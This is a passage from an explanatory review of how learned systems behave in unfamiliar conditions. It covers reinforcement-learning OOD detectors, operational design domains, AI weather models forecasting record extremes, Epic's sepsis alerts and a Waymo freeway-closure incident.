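Detectors for agents that act over many steps are also hard to evaluate. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested 15 of them in six simulated environments, including walking robots and a lunar lander. Their own detector used two learned models, one that predicted the next state from the current state and action, and one that worked backwards from the next state to the current one. They hoped that comparing the two would cancel out steps that were merely hard to predict in either direction.

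The detector had the highest average AUROC of the 15, at 0.958. But when the researchers removed the backward model and kept only the forward model, AUROC did not change significantly and the alarm came about two steps sooner. They recommend the simpler version, and write that without this comparison they would have credited the wrong mechanism.

They also checked for false successes by labelling everything after the first third of normal episodes as anomalous. Eight of the 15 detectors appeared to detect this non-existent anomaly, because their scores changed as an episode went on. A fairer test compares each score with the score at the same step of a matching normal episode. In an earlier experiment on the lunar lander, this correction reduced one detector's AUROC from 0.90 to 0.54, barely better than guessing.

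Even under the fairer test, the thresholds produced alarms on about 5% of normal steps, or around 50 in a normal 1,000-step episode. Mittag and colleagues warn that false alarms cause unnecessary shutdowns and can lead operators to ignore the detector.

### Declared operating domains

Engineers of autonomous vehicles and robots reduce the number of unfamiliar situations by declaring in advance the conditions in which a system may operate. These conditions, called the operational design domain, can include limits on rainfall, wind speed or road type. The developers then write a safety case, a structured argument with documented evidence that the system is acceptably safe. Its claims apply only within the declared domain. Hodge and colleagues explain that the safety case must be approved before deployment and that developers must maintain it for as long as the system is in use.

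If the system's domain allows a certain amount of rain and a sensor measures more, an alarm means that the system has left its domain, and no learned detector is needed. A situation can also lie inside the domain but outside what the training data cover. An OOD detector can help here, and an alarm means that the safety case relied on incomplete data. If the data were adequate but the model still failed to learn, an unfamiliarity alarm cannot be expected to sound, so developers have to find those gaps by testing for errors.

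Hodge and colleagues want requirements for detectors to be measurable, with a stated false positive rate at a stated recall. Such a requirement should also name the test data, because a detector can meet its target on every shift listed and still miss others. In the MOOD results, the same monitor at the same threshold caught 90% of one kind of unfamiliar failure and less than 1% of another.

A detector built into the model it monitors is efficient, but its performance depends on that model, as with the CoinRun agent's features. A separate detector takes more resources but provides more independent evidence for the safety case.

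Developers must also decide at the design stage what an alarm will trigger, such as a handover to a person or a switch to a simpler controller, because the system needs the hardware and software to respond in time. The safe response varies with the situation. A delivery robot can usually stop, but a car in a tunnel may be safer if it keeps moving, and an aircraft has to keep flying.

All of this is easier in a narrow domain. Hodge and colleagues note that a car meant to drive anywhere has the whole real world as its operating domain, so its safety case has to cover every unfamiliar situation.

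## Observations of weather, hospital and driving systems in unusual conditions

A weather model has no restricted operating domain, so it has to forecast whatever the atmosphere does next, including heat and storms beyond anything in its training data. Its forecasts are unusually easy to check, because the actual weather is observed within days and physics-based models forecast the same events from similar starting data. A storm that both kinds of model miss may simply have been hard to predict, but if only the learned model misses it, the cause is more likely to be how that model was built or trained.

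A physics-based model forecasts weather from the equations of atmospheric motion, which are the same whether or not the weather breaks a historical record. A typical learned model takes the present state of the atmosphere, predicts the state 6 or 12 hours later, and uses that prediction as the input for the next step. Most learned models train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

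Learned models now forecast weather very well on average. GraphCast, for example, beat HRES, a physics-based forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), on 90% of 1,380 measures, as Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) recount in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*. But record-breaking events are too rare to affect such averages much.

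### Training without strong cyclones

The clearest evidence about unseen storms comes from a controlled experiment in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues retrained FourCastNet, a learned weather model, on data from 1979 to 2015, leaving out every sample in which sea-level pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). Lower pressure means a stronger cyclone, and this threshold removed roughly the storms of Category 3 to 5. As a control, they trained other copies on a dataset of the same size that kept the strong cyclones but left out random samples instead.

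The researchers then tested the models on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, defined as storms with pressures below 970 hPa. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all forecasts from the control model and from a model trained on the full data fell below 970 hPa. Forecasts from the model trained without strong cyclones stayed above 980 hPa. When the researchers started this model from a storm stronger than any in its training set, it forecast that the storm would weaken.

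The three models scored similarly on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones, so ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem. The forecasts also contained no warning, and a forecaster would have seen a moderate storm instead of a devastating one.

The model's training set still contained many mid-latitude winter storms with pressures below 988 hPa, but it had no examples of pressures that low in a storm with the structure of a tropical cyclone. A tropical cyclone draws its energy from rising moist air and has its strongest winds near the centre, while mid-latitude storms draw their energy from temperature contrasts and have a different wind pattern.

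Two further versions were trained without strong cyclones from just one ocean basin, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. Both forecast Category 5 storms in that basin much better than the model trained without any strong cyclones, and they predicted pressures well below 970 hPa for many of them. The model could apply what it had learned in one ocean to similar storms in another, although its inputs implicitly encode location. The experiment covers one early model and one kind of weather. Sun and colleagues expect other models to have the same limitation because those models learn in much the same way, but the team did not test any.

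*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) reports a more hopeful result from a different kind of model, a rainfall generator trained without the 96 storm windows that had the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey. When given the first rainfall of each withheld storm and instructed to generate an extreme one, the model produced many storms beyond the boundary used to exclude storms from training. The instruction makes this task easier than forecasting, where a model must predict whether a storm will become extreme.

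### Dubai's rainfall in April 2024

On 16 April 2024, Dubai Airport recorded 144 mm of rain, about a year and a half's worth, and another station in the United Arab Emirates recorded 259.5 mm (Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*). In the ERA5 reanalysis, average rainfall over a 100-kilometre square around the city peaked at 60 mm in 12 hours. The highest value for that square in the training data of two learned models, GraphCast and FuXi, was 33 mm.

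GraphCast nevertheless forecast a peak of 55 mm five days ahead and about 41 mm eight days ahead. In *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) attribute this to "translocation", meaning that the model had learned from similar storms elsewhere. The combination of wind and humidity, which produced a very strong flow of moist air from the south, was unprecedented around Dubai, although neither was unprecedented separately. But the training data contained many storms of the same type, with as much rain or more, between 20 and 50 degrees north.

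The researchers also measured which inputs affect GraphCast's rainfall forecast for Dubai. Most of the influence was local, but some came from as far away as the eastern Atlantic and the eastern Pacific, so the model could have drawn on distant weather. This is weaker evidence than the cyclone experiment because GraphCast was not retrained without the similar storms, which would have taken too many resources. FuXi, which was trained on the same years, got the timing and location right, but its five-day forecast stayed below the old maximum of 33 mm. Having similar storms in the training data was therefore not enough by itself to produce a forecast above that maximum.

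GraphCast did poorly on the hemisphere's heaviest storms of this type, those with more than 90 mm of rain in 12 hours. Its training data contained few or no stronger storms. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the Dubai rain fairly accurately, so the event shows that a learned model can handle record rainfall for a location, but not that it does so better than a physics-based model.

### Record heat, cold and wind

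A model can forecast a single storm unusually well or badly. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, instead collected every case in 2018 and 2020 in which a place on land broke its 1979–2017 record for that calendar month. For 2020 this gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Neighbouring places often broke records in the same event, and each was counted separately.

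GraphCast, FuXi and a third learned model, Pangu-Weather, mostly had smaller errors than HRES across all weather, but HRES did better than all three on the record-breaking events at almost every lead time (the interval between issuing a forecast and the weather it describes). The learned models forecast too few records and underestimated their intensity, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken. Zhang and colleagues concluded that such models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

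Two studies from October 2026 dispute that conclusion: *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) and *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026). Both point out that the three learned models give a single forecast and that training on squared error makes this forecast an average over possible outcomes. Even a perfect average will be too low on days selected because they turned out to be extreme.

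Suppose tomorrow's temperature is normally distributed with a mean of 38°C and a standard deviation of 2°C, and the record is 40°C. The ideal forecast of the average is 38°C. The temperature exceeds the record on 16% of such days and averages 41.1°C on those days, so the forecast is 3.1°C too low on average. On days above 42°C, it is 4.7°C too low on average. The average error grows with the margin above the record, even though the forecast cannot be improved.

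This explains the pattern in the learned models' errors, but not by itself why HRES did better. HRES is a single physics-based run, representing one possible future. If it were a random draw from the same normal distribution, it would also be 3.1°C too low on average on the record days, because the draw does not depend on what happens later. Its typical error would also be larger than that of the average forecast. Wessel and colleagues found that on record days HRES was warmer than the mean of ECMWF's set of physics-based runs more than 80% of the time, whereas a random draw would be warmer about half the time. HRES must therefore have run warmer than the other runs in these situations or used information that they lacked, perhaps because of its finer grid.

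The comparison also depends on the reference data. Forecasters lack accurate measurements at every point on Earth, so they score forecasts against ERA5 or against HRES-fc0, the starting state of ECMWF's high-resolution forecast (HRES). For 2022, ERA5 contained 622,799 cases of record heat and HRES-fc0 contained 795,818, but only 317,268 cases appeared in both. Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined the 2020 forecasts on a coarser grid. On heat and cold records, the three learned models had smaller errors than HRES when scored against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when scored against HRES-fc0. On observed wind records, HRES had smaller errors with either reference, so its advantage on wind is the best-supported part of the original finding.

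Zhang and colleagues had anticipated some of these objections. They repeated the comparison using versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather adapted to ECMWF's operational data, with HRES-fc0 as the common reference. In a separate check, they selected cases by the forecast instead of the outcome. HRES performed better in both tests. But *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) uses a score that first recalibrates every forecast in the same way, and by that score a version of GraphCast started from operational data generally beats HRES on monthly records. GraphCast's raw forecasts may be too mild and still contain useful information about which days will be extreme.

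### Forecasts that give probabilities

A fairer comparison uses ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four learned ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble over land in 2022. Their main score, for heat and wind, is

∫ [F(z) − 1{x ≤ z}]² dz, from the threshold u upwards

where F(z) is the forecast probability that the value will be at most z, x is the actual value, and 1{x ≤ z} is 1 if x is at most z and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. With u set at the old record, the score penalises both missed records and false alarms, and the average includes every day, so it avoids selecting cases by their outcome.

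Two days ahead, the learned ensembles' scores were 18% to 34% better than the physics-based ensemble's for heat and 34% to 41% better for cold. Ten days ahead, they were only 2% to 10% better for heat and 9% to 17% better for cold. For wind two days ahead, three of the learned ensembles scored 16% to 19% better, but the smallest scored 29% worse.

For heat, the learned ensembles' advantage grew as the threshold rose further beyond the record, but much of this growth came from days without extreme heat, so it does not necessarily contradict the idea that learned models fail there. At a threshold two local standard deviations beyond the record, the physics-based ensemble forecast such heat about eight times as often as it occurred, and the learned ensembles gained by raising fewer false alarms. Only 28 cases of such heat occurred, many of them possibly part of the same event. In those cases,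 the forecasts of WeatherNext 2, one of the learned ensembles, were 18% worse than the physics-based ones, although its overall score was 61% better.

Wessel and colleagues checked the result for heat against 5,778 weather stations. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 improved the probability forecasts of record heat by 10% over the physics-based ensemble, and an operational version of GenCast, another learned ensemble, improved them by 7%. Between 62% and 63% of the stations' heat records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 50% to 52% for the learned ones. Learned forecasts were therefore better but still left half of the records outside their range. (Some of this gap arises because a station measures one point and a forecast covers a whole grid cell.)

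A simple statistical correction of the physics-based ensemble also removed much of its disadvantage. Scored against HRES-fc0, the raw ensemble missed 39% to 45% of records in this way, compared with 9% to 16% for the corrected ensemble and 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. The learned models remained ahead on the stricter probability scores. Wessel and colleagues claim only that limits on extrapolation did not make the learned forecasts of record heat worse than the physics-based ones, and say they have not ruled out such limits.

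### Where cyclones go and how strong they get

In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (October 2026), Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues scored ensemble forecasts of 178 tropical cyclones by the probability each gave to the places where the storm actually went. For 41 storms in 2025, every ensemble produced enough identifiable tracks to compare. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, beat the physics-based ensemble on about 90% of these storms, and an operational version of GenCast did so on 78%. In an earlier set of 106 storms, two models trained only on ERA5 beat the physics-based ensemble on 68% and 58%.

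Both operational models still forecast peak winds that were too weak. One possible reason is that they failed to extrapolate. Another is that ERA5 itself underestimates cyclone winds, so a model can reproduce its training data correctly and still forecast winds that are too weak. Both models had also trained on HRES-fc0, which has stronger winds, but their forecast intensities stayed closer to ERA5. They did reproduce the tendency of stronger winds to accompany lower pressure, with rank correlations of −0.83 and −0.84, compared with −0.88 in HRES-fc0.

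These gains are compatible with FourCastNet's failure on unseen cyclones. FGN trained on decades of weather that included strong cyclones, so a Category 5 storm in 2025 was rare but not unlike anything in its training data. Testing whether FGN can extrapolate would require removing those storms from its training data and repeating the test. The two studies also measured different things. Large-scale winds steer a cyclone, and these winds are usually ordinary even when the storm is not. The retrained FourCastNet forecast the paths of Category 5 storms about as well as the full model did, but its forecasts of their strength were badly wrong.

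*AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better overall than physics-based models between 2020 and 2024, but did worse on rare storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

The training data included storms like Dubai's from elsewhere in the hemisphere, but none from Dubai itself. The same may be true of many of the local records in the 2020 and 2022 comparisons. A broken record therefore does not establish that the training data lacked a similar atmospheric state. Messori and colleagues, who reviewed 73 peer-reviewed papers, nevertheless conclude that physics-based models perform better on record-breaking events. Almost all the evaluations of records they found used single-forecast models, and they excluded papers that had not been peer reviewed.

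Sometimes a learned model seems to get an extreme event right because part of it was typical. In December 2022, a cold front brought record temperature drops to the US High Plains. Messori and colleagues report that learned models predicted the front's arrival better than physics-based models, which moved it too slowly, but the learned models did not reproduce the sudden drop in temperature. Researchers who studied the front suspect that the learned models had simply learned how fast fronts usually travel.

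Forecasters can combine the strengths of physics-based and learned models. During the July 2023 floods in northern China, a regional physics-based model gave useful forecasts of 400 mm of rain three days ahead when another physics-based model supplied data on the surrounding weather, and 8.5 days ahead when Pangu-Weather, a learned model, supplied that data.

### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have no physics-based model of their patients to compare a learned model with, and even the correct answer can be disputed. A well-known case is the model sold by Epic, a maker of hospital record software, to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection for which early treatment matters. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, checked the model's scores for about 38,000 hospital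 stays at the University of Michigan. The AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert threshold they studied, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. About one in eight flagged patients had sepsis.

Michigan's patients may have differed from those in the training data, which came from other hospitals and earlier years, but several other explanations fit the same figures:

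- The two groups defined sepsis, and the time at which it began, differently. A model can predict one definition well and another poorly on the same patients.
- The score depends on the question. In the same Michigan data, the AUROC was 0.76 for predicting sepsis within the next four hours.
- Doctors' behaviour enters the record. If a model's score rises when a doctor orders tests for infection, it will warn later in a hospital where doctors order them later, even if the patients are identical.
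- Treatment changes the outcome. If an alert leads to early antibiotics and the patient never develops sepsis, the record contains what looks like a false alarm.

In April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Michigan's hospital switched the sepsis model off because of spurious alerts, as Finlayson and colleagues report in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). A study of 24 US hospitals by Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) found that daily alerts rose by 43% after the first COVID-19 cases, while the number of patients fell by 35%. The model may have mistaken signs of COVID-19 for sepsis. But some of the extra alerts may have been correct, because COVID-19 can cause sepsis and because hospitals had postponed routine operations, which left them with sicker patients on average. Alert counts alone cannot separate these effects. Doctors would have to review the flagged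 patients and a sample of unflagged ones, using one definition of sepsis throughout.

### Waymo's cars in a freeway closure

In November 2026, several of Waymo's driverless cars entered a construction closure on a freeway, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. "Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans..." (Fortune, November 2026) reports these events along with the company's own safety analysis, which found that Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026.

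Neither finding is much evidence for or against the other. Waymo says that the closure incident involved no injuries or collisions, so it would not have added to the count of injury crashes even if the count had run until November. The low average rate is also weak evidence about freeway closures, because they make up few of the miles counted.

The cars' behaviour does not establish that unfamiliar inputs caused the incident. The vision system may have failed to recognise an unusual arrangement of cones. Or it may have recognised everything, while an outdated map listed the road as open or the planning software ranked the closed lane as the best way forward. The car that tried to pass the patrol cars may have identified them correctly and treated them as stopped vehicles to drive around. In that case, an OOD detector on the camera images would not be expected to raise an alarm.

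In the incident, several cars made the same mistake at the same place, probably because they run the same software. A test of one car could not have revealed this. Human drivers also enter closures by mistake, but they have different habits, so the next driver will often notice what the last one missed. In a fleet, a single gap in the software can affect every car that arrives until somebody intervenes.

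Finding the cause would require an experiment. Engineers can replay the recorded sensor data through the software and check whether it detected the cones and the patrol cars. They can then correct the map, or move the cones to a more usual position, and rerun the same minutes with everything else unchanged. If only moving the cones changes what the car does, an unfamiliar input is the likely explanation. If correcting the map is enough to keep the car out, the estimator may have been working as intended.
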